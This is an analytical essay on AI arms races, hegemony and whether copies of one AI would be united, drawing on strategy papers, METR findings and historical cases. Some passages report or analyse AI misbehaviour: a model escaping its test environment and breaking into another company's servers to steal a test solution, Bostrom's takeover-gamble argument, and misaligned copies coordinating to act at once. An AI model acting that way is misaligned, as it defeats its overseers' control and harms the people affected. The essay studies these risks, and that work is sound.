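Rendall and colleagues argue that if a state tries to reach superintelligence first, a rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, or the state might lose control of the AI.

A country that races for AI dominance might be overtaken by a rival, because at most one country can win and each country that speeds up gives the others a reason to do the same. The United States is ahead today, as Britain was in battleships in 1906, but an early lead does not guarantee that a country will stay ahead. This risk would not by itself dissuade a government determined to race, which could argue that it would be even more likely to fall behind if it didn't.

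Each side would automate more of its military decisions, which would raise the risk of war by leaving people less time to think in a crisis. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system set a precedent for automating nuclear decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to copy it. AI power is also much harder to count than missiles, and tests of models' abilities are imprecise, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. One could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss such dangers. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open talks on AI, and before their September meeting the United States proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI incidents, according to Zee News.

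A superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, might have aims of its own, so an AI arms race carries a risk of loss of control that earlier arms races did not. The race increases this risk because laboratories in a hurry have less time to test their systems, and governments afraid of losing are reluctant to slow them down with safety rules.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses this to argue against racing to build superintelligence. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence could overpower a superpower's military. If it could, it could also overpower the state that built it. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because slower growth would let rivals catch up. But extremely fast growth is also when the owner is most likely to lose control of it.

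A state trying to dominate others through AI would have to get past three barriers: a war with its rivals, a loss of control to the AI, and a concentration of power at home that could destroy its own political system. If it had a 70% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all three would be only 34%. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows that a state with fairly good odds at each stage can still be more likely to fail than succeed.

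There is already some evidence that AI developers can briefly lose control of a model. The same Hindustan Times column describes an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped a test environment the company believed was secure, broke into another company's servers and stole the solution to a test problem. The model was trying to pass a test and had no apparent aim of dominating anyone.

Aschenbrenner accepts that control is a serious problem but argues that a large lead would help to solve it, because the leader could pause to make its systems safe. That is the best argument for racing, but it needs a lead much longer than six months and a leader willing to use it for safety. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller draw on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They propose making the AI ecosystem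 more resilient, so that the United States would have less to fear from a rival that reached AGI first. This seems more promising than a race if superintelligence arrives gradually, but if it arrives within months, there may not be time to build much resilience.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

These arguments for racing all assume that a rival is racing too. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

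China's official plans mostly concern adoption. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 and to spread Chinese applications along the Belt and Road. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's Robots vs. America's Chatbots*, McGee describes companies using "good enough" AI to guide robotic arms, screen hospital patients and find defects on production lines. According to a May 2026 JPMorganChase report, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable advantage, while China is betting that adoption, scale and integration into physical systems will matter more.

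Some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long named AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was aiming for artificial superintelligence. Foreign observers can therefore conclude that China is racing to build advanced AI if they quote company founders, or that it is focused on practical uses if they quote the State Council.

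The shortage of chips makes Beijing's intentions even harder to judge. A government that wanted superintelligence but lacked the computing power might also promote factory robots and cheap models. Beijing's behaviour so far is consistent with either wanting superintelligence or not, though a government in an all-out race would hardly have let local authorities scatter scarce chips across half-empty data centres.

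American companies have a commercial interest in the idea of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have used it since 2017 to win military contracts and fend off regulation. In January 2025, for example, the chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data and services to the Pentagon, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The companies' commercial interest is a reason to want better evidence than their own warnings, though those warnings may still be true.

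American companies, more than the American government, are running the AI race. The government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. To become an AI hegemon, the American state would have to keep control of companies that it did not build and does not fund. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt compare these companies to the East India Company, which conquered much of India with a private army before the British government took over its territories in 1858. Modern AI companies have no armies and cannot export chips without a government's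 permission, so the state starts from a stronger position than the British government did.

How China uses its planned network of data centres would be a better sign of its aims than anything its leaders say. State-owned companies would run the network, and long-term government bonds would fund most of it. If Beijing used it to serve hospitals and factories across the provinces, that would fit a strategy of spreading the use of AI. If it gave most of the chips to one or two laboratories to train ever larger models, the United States would have much better grounds for saying that China had joined the race.

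## Whether an AI power could grow faster than its rivals could unite

A state or company that pulled ahead in AI would still face all its rivals. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that it could win by growing faster than they could unite. The essay responds to a public conversation between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas about whether there might one day be only one company.

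The essay describes the contest with two pairs of variables. The first pair is the would-be hegemon's power and the speed at which it gains more. The second is the threatened actors' willingness to combine, which the essay calls "coalescability", and their combined strength, or counterpower. The would-be hegemon wins if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power, called "escape velocity", before the others recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out.

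Superintelligence might let an AI power grow faster than its rivals could unite, because it could replace much human labour. If anyone with enough computing power could launch thousands of capable agents within hours, a startup could no longer beat a large company by being smarter or more agile. According to the essay, AI researchers better than any human could arrive between 2027 and 2029, and a company with $10 billion of revenue in 2025 could then reach tens of trillions in less than four years. The essay says a hegemon would be much less likely if the same change took ten years.

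### What stopped earlier conquerors

The history only partly fits the essay's account of its three historical cases, Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. According to the essay, each expanded faster than its opponents could coordinate, and failed when its expansion slowed and gave them time to unite.

Napoleon's enemies had plenty of warning. They had already formed two coalitions against France when Napoleon took power in 1799, and they formed three more over the next ten years. These failed largely because the members fought and made peace separately. Napoleon beat Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Russia in 1807. The next coalition succeeded after Napoleon lost most of an army of about 600,000 men in Russia. In March 1814 its members agreed not to make peace separately.

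The alliance that defeated Germany and Japan formed mainly because those two countries attacked its future members. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939 and sold it oil and grain until Germany invaded in June 1941. The United States entered the war when Japan attacked it that December, and Germany declared war on it four days later. A company that grew by selling AI would not give its rivals such an obvious reason to unite, and many of those rivals would be its customers.

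Japan's case also shows how quickly rivals can act when they control something the rising power needs. Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, and within days the United States, Britain and the Dutch colonial government froze Japan's assets, which cut off most of its oil. But the freeze came almost ten years after Japan seized Manchuria, and Japan responded by going to war.

Qin is a harder case for the essay because it won slowly. Its rivals had more than a century to stop it and formed several coalitions, the last in 241 BC, but Qin kept dividing them. Rivals that cannot stay united may lose even if they have plenty of time.

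Modern China's rise was slow too. By official figures, its economy grew by about 9.5% a year from 1978 to 2017, a 34-fold increase, or about five doublings. The United States' national security strategy did not name China as a power challenging it until December 2017. Until then, most countries had helped China to grow because they profited from trading with it. Asian countries' balancing against China is still only partial. So slow growth gives rivals time to unite, but they may not use it. Even so, China did not become a hegemon, because it started poor and its main rival was also growing.

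### Doublings before a response

If a power doubles every d months and its rivals need T months to respond, it doubles T/d times before they do, growing by a factor of 2^(T/d). If a company's revenue rises a thousandfold in four years, from $10 billion to $10 trillion, it doubles about ten times, so d is about 4.8 months.

| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth in six months | Growth in three years |
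| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's economy at 9.5% a year | 7.6 years | 1.05 times | 1.3 times |
| An economy growing at 12% a year | about 6 years | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| A company going from $10 billion to $10 trillion in four years | 4.8 months | 2.4 times | about 180 times |

If a coalition takes three years to form against a fast-growing economy, its opponent will have grown by less than 50% in that time. This company would grow far more over the same period, but its revenue would still be only about $1.8 trillion, roughly a third of what the American federal government collects in a year. After one more year it would be $10 trillion, nearly twice the government's revenue. Because most of the growth in dollars comes in that fourth year, a rival that has already waited three years can still act in time, but cannot wait much longer.

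Anthropic has recently grown faster than this imaginary company. According to the essay, its annual recurring revenue, the yearly income implied by its current sales, rose from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling every 2.1 months. At that pace, its revenue would exceed world output in about two years, so growth has to slow. Amodei has said that revenue of around a trillion dollars is possible within one to two years. To reach that from $47 billion, revenue would have to double every 2.7 to 5.4 months, which is slower than the recent pace but still very fast for a company of that size.

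Revenue is only a rough measure of power. An AI company passes much of its revenue on to the suppliers of its chips and electricity, and it must obey governments that can tax it, regulate it or arrest its managers. The essay suggests tracking companies' revenue growth and countries' shares of the world's AI computing power. Computing power seems the better measure for both, because a company that wants to run millions of AI researchers needs the chips, regardless of its revenue.

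### What a lead is worth

The AI researcher Beren Millidge approaches the problem from the leader's side, in a blog post about whether one AI or many will dominate. Millidge sets out what the first AI to improve itself would need in order to gain a decisive strategic advantage:

- a long enough lead over its rivals
- high returns to self-improvement, so that each gain makes the next one easier
- short cycles of improvement
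- a way to turn capability into power before the rivals catch up

Together, the first three conditions require the AI's capability to double in much less time than the length of its lead. If the leader and its rivals all double at the same rate, a leader six months ahead will always be 2^(6/d) times as capable as the next competitor, where d is the doubling time in months. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only 1.4 times as capable, and two rivals together exceed it. If it doubles every three months, the leader is four times as capable, and five rivals would have to combine. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable, and a coalition would need 65 rivals, more than the number of serious AI developers in the world. This calculation favors the coalition by assuming that rivals can simply add their capabilities together. It also assumes that capability has a natural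 unit, although none exists.

Capability doubles steadily only if an AI that is twice as capable also improves itself twice as fast (linear returns). If returns are lower, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Suppose capability grows with the square of the time spent on self-improvement, and the leader starts six months before its rival. Six months after the rival starts, the leader is four times as capable (12² ÷ 6²). Two years after the rival starts, the leader is only 1.6 times as capable (30² ÷ 24²), and the ratio keeps falling.

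Millidge thinks returns are probably below linear. Developers have had to double training resources for each equal-sized improvement in a model's predictions, and algorithms have improved at a roughly steady rate even though the number of people working on them has grown fast. The main counterexample is Moore's law, the repeated doubling of computing power over decades, which as far as Millidge knows did not need an exponential increase in spending or staff. Nobody has direct evidence about an AI that does all the research itself.

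The time needed to train a model also makes a runaway lead less likely. Training often takes three to six months, so a developer with a six-month lead could complete only one or two cycles before its closest rival caught up. The cycles could be much shorter if an AI improved the software around a model instead, or learned new skills without retraining.

The last condition is the hardest to judge. Millidge considers a cyberattack the fastest route, because an AI that broke into a rival laboratory's computers could delete the laboratory's models or introduce small, hard-to-find errors. But the defenders would have AI almost as good as the attacker's. Buying up all the chips or winning political office would probably take longer than a lead of a few months.

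A leader could also win without a sudden breakthrough, by compounding a small advantage for years. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which a large empire gains more land, science and soldiers until nobody can stop it. This usually happens against computer opponents, because human players see it coming and unite against whoever is ahead. Millidge therefore expects a group of competing AIs unless growth is extremely fast. But Millidge admits that players in a game can talk instantly and want only to win, whereas real states communicate badly and have other goals. Napoleon's enemies, for example, went through five failed coalitions before they learned to unite effectively. Copies of one AI might also coordinate better than its rivals do, which would make the coalition's task harder.

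### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most striking recent figures are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the log-perplexity of the company's models on a sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity falls as predictions improve, and it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

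A model at about 0.76 began to solve major open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Moving from 0.76 to that range would take five or six months at the new pace, compared with roughly three years at the old one.

If AI caused most of this acceleration, rivals might have very little time to unite. But OpenAI attributes it mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI did help design its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) interprets the graph as a one-off recovery, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then two years of ordinary human research paid off at once. The data are consistent with this, since pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz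 points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. If gw is right, the curve should flatten again soon.

Log-perplexity also doesn't capture what models gain from the second stage of training, in which they learn by trial and error to reason and carry out tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this objection and publishes Anthropic's own curve. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan's figures put OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 at almost the same log-perplexity, about 0.90, but at 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

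Broader indices show a milder acceleration. OpenAI's version of one such index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The research group Epoch AI, which created the index, estimates a rise of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, far less than a sevenfold difference.

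The best evidence on AI's own contribution comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) recounts that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though METR called that number very uncertain.

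If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is a large effect for a technology that could barely help with research two years ago, but it is far short of an AI whose capability doubles every month. Competitors with similar models also get a similar boost. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next year, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

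nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025, after which it overtook OpenAI. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same method later. In that case, the episode shows how an advantage spreads from one laboratory to another, which is the opposite of escape velocity. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered its most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot decide between the two explanations.

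OpenAI's figures on its own researchers also show rapid but uneven progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. Some of this rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers handed over. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

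Knowing what to try is the harder part of research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

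METR also directly tested how well AI turns money into better AI, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models each had up to $10,000 to improve on an already highly optimised record. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, and were cheaper than human researchers only for budgets of up to $3,300. This is weak evidence for high returns to self-improvement, but the test dates from July, and the companies behind both models have released much stronger ones since.

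### How narrow the gaps are

By Millidge's first condition, nobody is close to escape. American and Chinese models are six to nine months apart on the estimates above, and the leading American companies are closer to one another than that. Microsoft's base model, MAI-2, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is unusually fair because both companies used the same data and divided the text into tokens in the same way. But Microsoft has a special relationship with OpenAI, so other companies may be further behind.

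When AI progress speeds up, the same lead in time can become a larger lead in ability. A six-month lead was worth about 0.011 in log-perplexity at the pace of 2022–2025, and is worth 0.078 at the pace of 2026. With the larger gap, the leader's model may be able to do things that the follower's cannot. If the acceleration continues, a six-month lead that meant little in 2025 could become decisive.

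Rivals also have to know that the leader is pulling ahead. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Those models finished training between July and October, and METR published its report on 5 November, so outsiders learned of them within about four months. That is faster than the decades it took to recognise China's rise, but it depended on Anthropic inviting METR, which a company that wanted to hide its lead would not have done.

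### The June 2026 withdrawal

A single government can sometimes check an AI company without a coalition. The US Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, from all customers until 1 July.

No alliance of states has checked a rival this quickly. A company that doubled every 4.8 months would grow by only about 9% in 19 days. In comparing the leader's growth with the speed at which a coalition can form, the essay assumes that threatened actors have to find one another and agree, but a government with authority over the leader can skip both steps.

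The episode's implications for lasting control are less clear. The essay takes Anthropic's ability to prevail in its disputes with the government as evidence that the company's technology is becoming indispensable. But the government may also have lifted the restrictions because it had made its point, and it kept the power to impose them again. A better test of whether the technology is indispensable would be an order that lasted long enough to deprive the government of something it needed, such as a model its own agencies relied on.

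The harm done by withdrawing a model depends on how close the next competitor is. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could move to a model from OpenAI or Google that was nearly as good. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, the withdrawal would have hurt everyone who used its models, and the government would also have had to worry about losing ground to China. A government will therefore find it harder to use its counterpower if it waits until a company is clearly dominant.

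Stopping sales is also easier than stopping research, because a developer could withdraw a model from the public and still use it to build the next one. Even restrictions inside a laboratory may only shift the work to other models. In August, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra models, and the computing power it gave them for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the lost computing power went to its other models.

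The June order does not protect other countries either. If Washington can control the leading AI company, they risk facing an American hegemon instead of a corporate one. The essay predicts that a fast transition would favour the United States. In a reply to a comment, its author thinks that if the leading companies stay close together, the most likely hegemon would combine parts of the American government with a few critical groups of developers. China and the middle powers would have to oppose that combination with an ordinary coalition, which is slow to build.

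The companies have proposed another check. On 12 September, Amodei called for all the leading laboratories to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that no developer would cross until it could better understand and monitor its models. An agreement like this would hold back the leader as well as its rivals, without the rivals having to defeat it.

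An agreement to slow AI development would need a measure that all the companies trusted, and they have not agreed on one. A limit based only on log-perplexity would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. Kaplan prefers a mixture of capability tests, outside auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. The companies would also have to bind themselves. Anthropic's share prospectus, which Mowshowitz quotes, says that its call to slow down "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

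## Whether copies of one AI would be more united than a state

A state or coalition can lose because its members want different things. Qin beat several coalitions by bribing and dividing their members, and Chinese rulers since then have struggled to make distant officials carry out orders as intended. Copies of one AI might not have this weakness. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and whoever has the weights can run as many identical copies as the available chips allow. If those copies shared one aim and trusted one another, millions of them could act on a single plan, and comparisons with human powers would understate how much power AI could gain.

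### Companies and states staffed by copies

Large companies save money by spreading fixed costs over more sales. But their employees hide information, compete for promotion and have to check one another's work. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that these coordination costs grow faster than the number of people involved, which is why companies eventually stop growing. Ten people form 45 pairs who might disagree, and a hundred people form 4,950. If every worker were an AGI that did what the chief executive intended, Dai expects almost all the costs of conflicting values to disappear. The company could then outgrow any that exists today. Dai sees no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI should not run everything.

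States could do this too. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* suggests that some governments will put all their country's productive resources under one AGI, perhaps loyal to a single leader, and will outcompete countries that refuse. But a rival with similar AI could copy the arrangement, so it would favour countries that are already large without giving the United States or China an advantage over the other. Conflicting values were also only one of the problems with central planning. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that planners lack the local knowledge that prices convey, and even perfectly loyal officials would have lacked it.

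AI might gather more of that knowledge than people can. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) points out that Google's chief executive sees only filtered reports from a company of about 200,000 people. An AI chief executive could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, have them oversee every product, and absorb what they learned. The company could also copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work.

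*AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to copy an AI and let the copies share knowledge. The essay compares AI with humanity's rise over the chimpanzees. No single human was clever enough to take over the world, but millions did it by learning from one another.

A reader commenting on *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that AIs from the same company can probably coordinate better than AIs from rival companies. According to a reply, this holds both for corrigible AIs, which accept correction from the people in charge, and for AIs that share those people's values. Corrigible AIs could delegate work to copies that obey the same person, and AIs with shared values could trust one another because they want the same things. Each extra copy would then be worth more to a company that already had many, which would make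 a hegemon more likely.

Patel does not think one firm will inevitably absorb the whole economy. A company's plans need outside correction, which profits and losses now provide, and a firm without competitors might drift away from what customers want. Patel also expects a worse agency problem at the top, because the AIs running the company would know everything about it and the shareholders would know almost nothing.

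The biggest weakness in the argument for unity may be that copies of one AI could all be disloyal together. An emperor had thousands of officials who might disobey, but each could do only limited harm, and the emperor could set one against another. The owner of an AI workforce would in effect have the same official in every post. Orders would reach every county intact if that official were loyal, but if it were not, the owner would have nobody else to send.

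### Why an AI might use an advantage that people would not

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 to take over the world, although some prominent people wanted it to attack the Soviet Union first. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which summarises a chapter by Bostrom, names among them the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who held this view at times. In 1946 the United States instead proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would have controlled nuclear weapons and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed penalties for breaking the rules. The plan collapsed because Stalin saw that the American side could outvote the Soviet Union.

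Bostrom thinks that much of what restrained the United States might not restrain an AI. People rarely stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states are similarly cautious. An AI might instead value resources in strict proportion to their amount. Suppose such an AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and could attempt a takeover with a 10% chance of gaining everything and a 90% chance of ending up with nothing. The attempt would raise its expected share from 1% to 10%, so it would try, although most governments would refuse those odds.

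People who seize power together also have to fear one another, whereas a single AI would have no factions to worry about. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* notes that conspirators worry about infiltrators and about a smaller group of insiders who might overthrow them. If 60% of a group can take power from the other 40%, a majority of the winners can later do the same to the rest.

A first strike in the 1940s would have meant bombing perhaps twenty Soviet cities, whereas a superintelligence might be able to disarm every other country without killing anyone.

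The argument about cost is the strongest of these because it would also apply to a human government that owned the superintelligence. The argument about risk depends on how developers train the AI, since an AI need not value resources in proportion to their amount. Bostrom lists bounded utility, meaning that extra resources add no value beyond some point, among the things that restrain people, and an AI could have it too. The argument about insiders assumes that copies of an AI would stay united.

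### Hubinger's case for similar AIs

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first advanced AIs would probably be very similar to one another. Training a model costs far more than running it, so a developer will run many copies instead of training a new model for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to build a rival. Those that build their own, such as governments that don't want to depend on another state's AI, will copy a proven method because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use each model to help build the next, so later models will tend to inherit its goals.

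Hubinger was mainly concerned with alignment, the extent to which an AI's goals match what people want. If advanced AIs are alike, they will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned, so people could not rely on aligned AIs to stop misaligned ones. Misaligned AIs could also cooperate easily and wait until they could all act at once, so there might be no smaller incident beforehand to warn people. Hubinger did not claim that one power would own all these AIs, and rival companies and states could each run similar systems.

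Critics asked in what respect the AIs would be alike. Two systems that use the same algorithm could end up with different goals if they receive different fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. Hubinger replied that once a model is capable enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and does not change whether it is aligned.

A later experiment counts against that reply. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selection of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, some of them in favour of AIs enslaving humans, while the original model gave none. A fairly small amount of extra training on a narrow task made a copy behave as if it had different values.

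Hubinger's prediction about licensing has held up better, since most businesses now use models from a handful of developers. Competition also tends to make rival designs converge. Another participant in the debate pointed out that the British, German and Japanese fighter planes of the Second World War were all metal monoplanes with powerful propeller engines. But these similar planes fought on opposite sides, so a shared design is little evidence of shared loyalty.

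### Same weights, same goals, same interests

Two systems have the same weights if one is an exact copy of the other. They have the same goal if both act to bring about the same outcome, and the same interests if whatever benefits one also benefits the other. These often come apart:

| Situation | Same weights | Same goal | Same interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of one model prove different parts of a theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes |
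| Copies of one model negotiate for a buyer and a seller | Yes | No | No |
| Two copies each try to stay running on a machine with room for one | Yes | Only in words | No |
| Two companies' models work on one customer's project | No | Yes | Partly |

The copies competing for one machine would each describe their goal as "keep me running", but "me" would refer to a different copy each time. Philosophers call such preferences indexical. Identical twins who both want the last seat on a train have the same conflict. Hubinger accepted that AIs would have some indexical preferences, especially if they worked for different people, but expected copies to settle these conflicts far more easily than people do.

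A copy's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its documents and its memory of earlier work. Suppose one copy of a model spends a year running a port while another runs a steelworks, both with orders to raise output. They will disagree about which site should get a new power line, and each will have a year of evidence for its own side. Their owner could pool the two memories, but this takes computing power, and something still has to decide which site matters more. If the owner instead retrains each copy on its own experience, even their weights will differ.

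Copies of one AI would also have difficulty trusting each other, because having identical weights does not let one copy know what instructions another has received, or whether an intruder has changed them. An organisation of copies would therefore still need passwords, records and inspections, much as a state does.

A ruler can test an order on one copy of an AI, see how that copy interprets it, and correct the wording before sending it to the rest, which no civil service allows. Beijing had no such test before officials in Hebei met an energy target by cutting off the electricity. The method works only if the trial resembles the real situation, but it could remove many of the misunderstandings that have troubled large states.

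### How similar different models' answers are

An AI power might be homogeneous even without using copies of one model if models from different companies were already nearly interchangeable. The best-known evidence of such similarity comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests, 50 times per request. People had made these requests to chatbots, asking for things like slogans and stories. Software turned each answer into a list of numbers and scored how close two answers were in meaning. Randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

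When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe an iPhone case, a DeepSeek model and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote identical mottos.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that random pairs are too low a baseline, because any two descriptions of an iPhone case will share words and a subject. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

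They also repeated the original study's most famous example, a request for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a weaver, and some offered several comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and rewording the request reliably produced more variety.

Neither study had people answer the same requests as the models, so neither can show that models are more alike than humans. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared the two in a 2025 study cited in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). They found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. The similarity is therefore probably real, although its size depends heavily on the measure.

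Similar answers suggest that models learned from similar text by similar methods, but are very weak evidence of a common purpose. A Chinese and an American model can both compare time to a river while serving rival customers under rival governments. Copies working on the same project, meanwhile, will produce very different text if one writes code and another writes the instructions for it. To test for a common purpose, an experimenter would have to give each system something to gain by not cooperating, and see whether they cooperated anyway.

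Similarity can still help systems that are already trying to cooperate. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, and most chose Grand Central Station. Two AIs that usually give the same first answer could coordinate this way more often than two people, but the same tendency would hinder them when they need to search different places.

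### Errors that models share

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, pairs of models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random. On another, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

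Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. With other characteristics held constant, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Some pairs may have hidden connections. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link.

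Comparing models' errors with random guessing shows that the errors are not independent, but it doesn't show that models are more alike than equally well-read people. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. When an exam question has a plausible wrong answer, students who have never met will choose it.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasters have equally large errors with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2r) ÷ 3 of one forecaster's error variance. That is 85% for the three models and 47% for three people with a correlation of 0.2. Averaging forecasts from several models therefore helps much less than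 averaging forecasts from several people.

The gap may be smaller than this suggests. When an unlikely event happens, all competent forecasters err in the same direction, so their errors correlate even if they reason independently. The human figures also come from earlier research that used different questions.

Voting among models has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The vote fell short partly because it counted the weaker models as much as the best one, but shared errors also kept the weaker models' mistakes from cancelling out.

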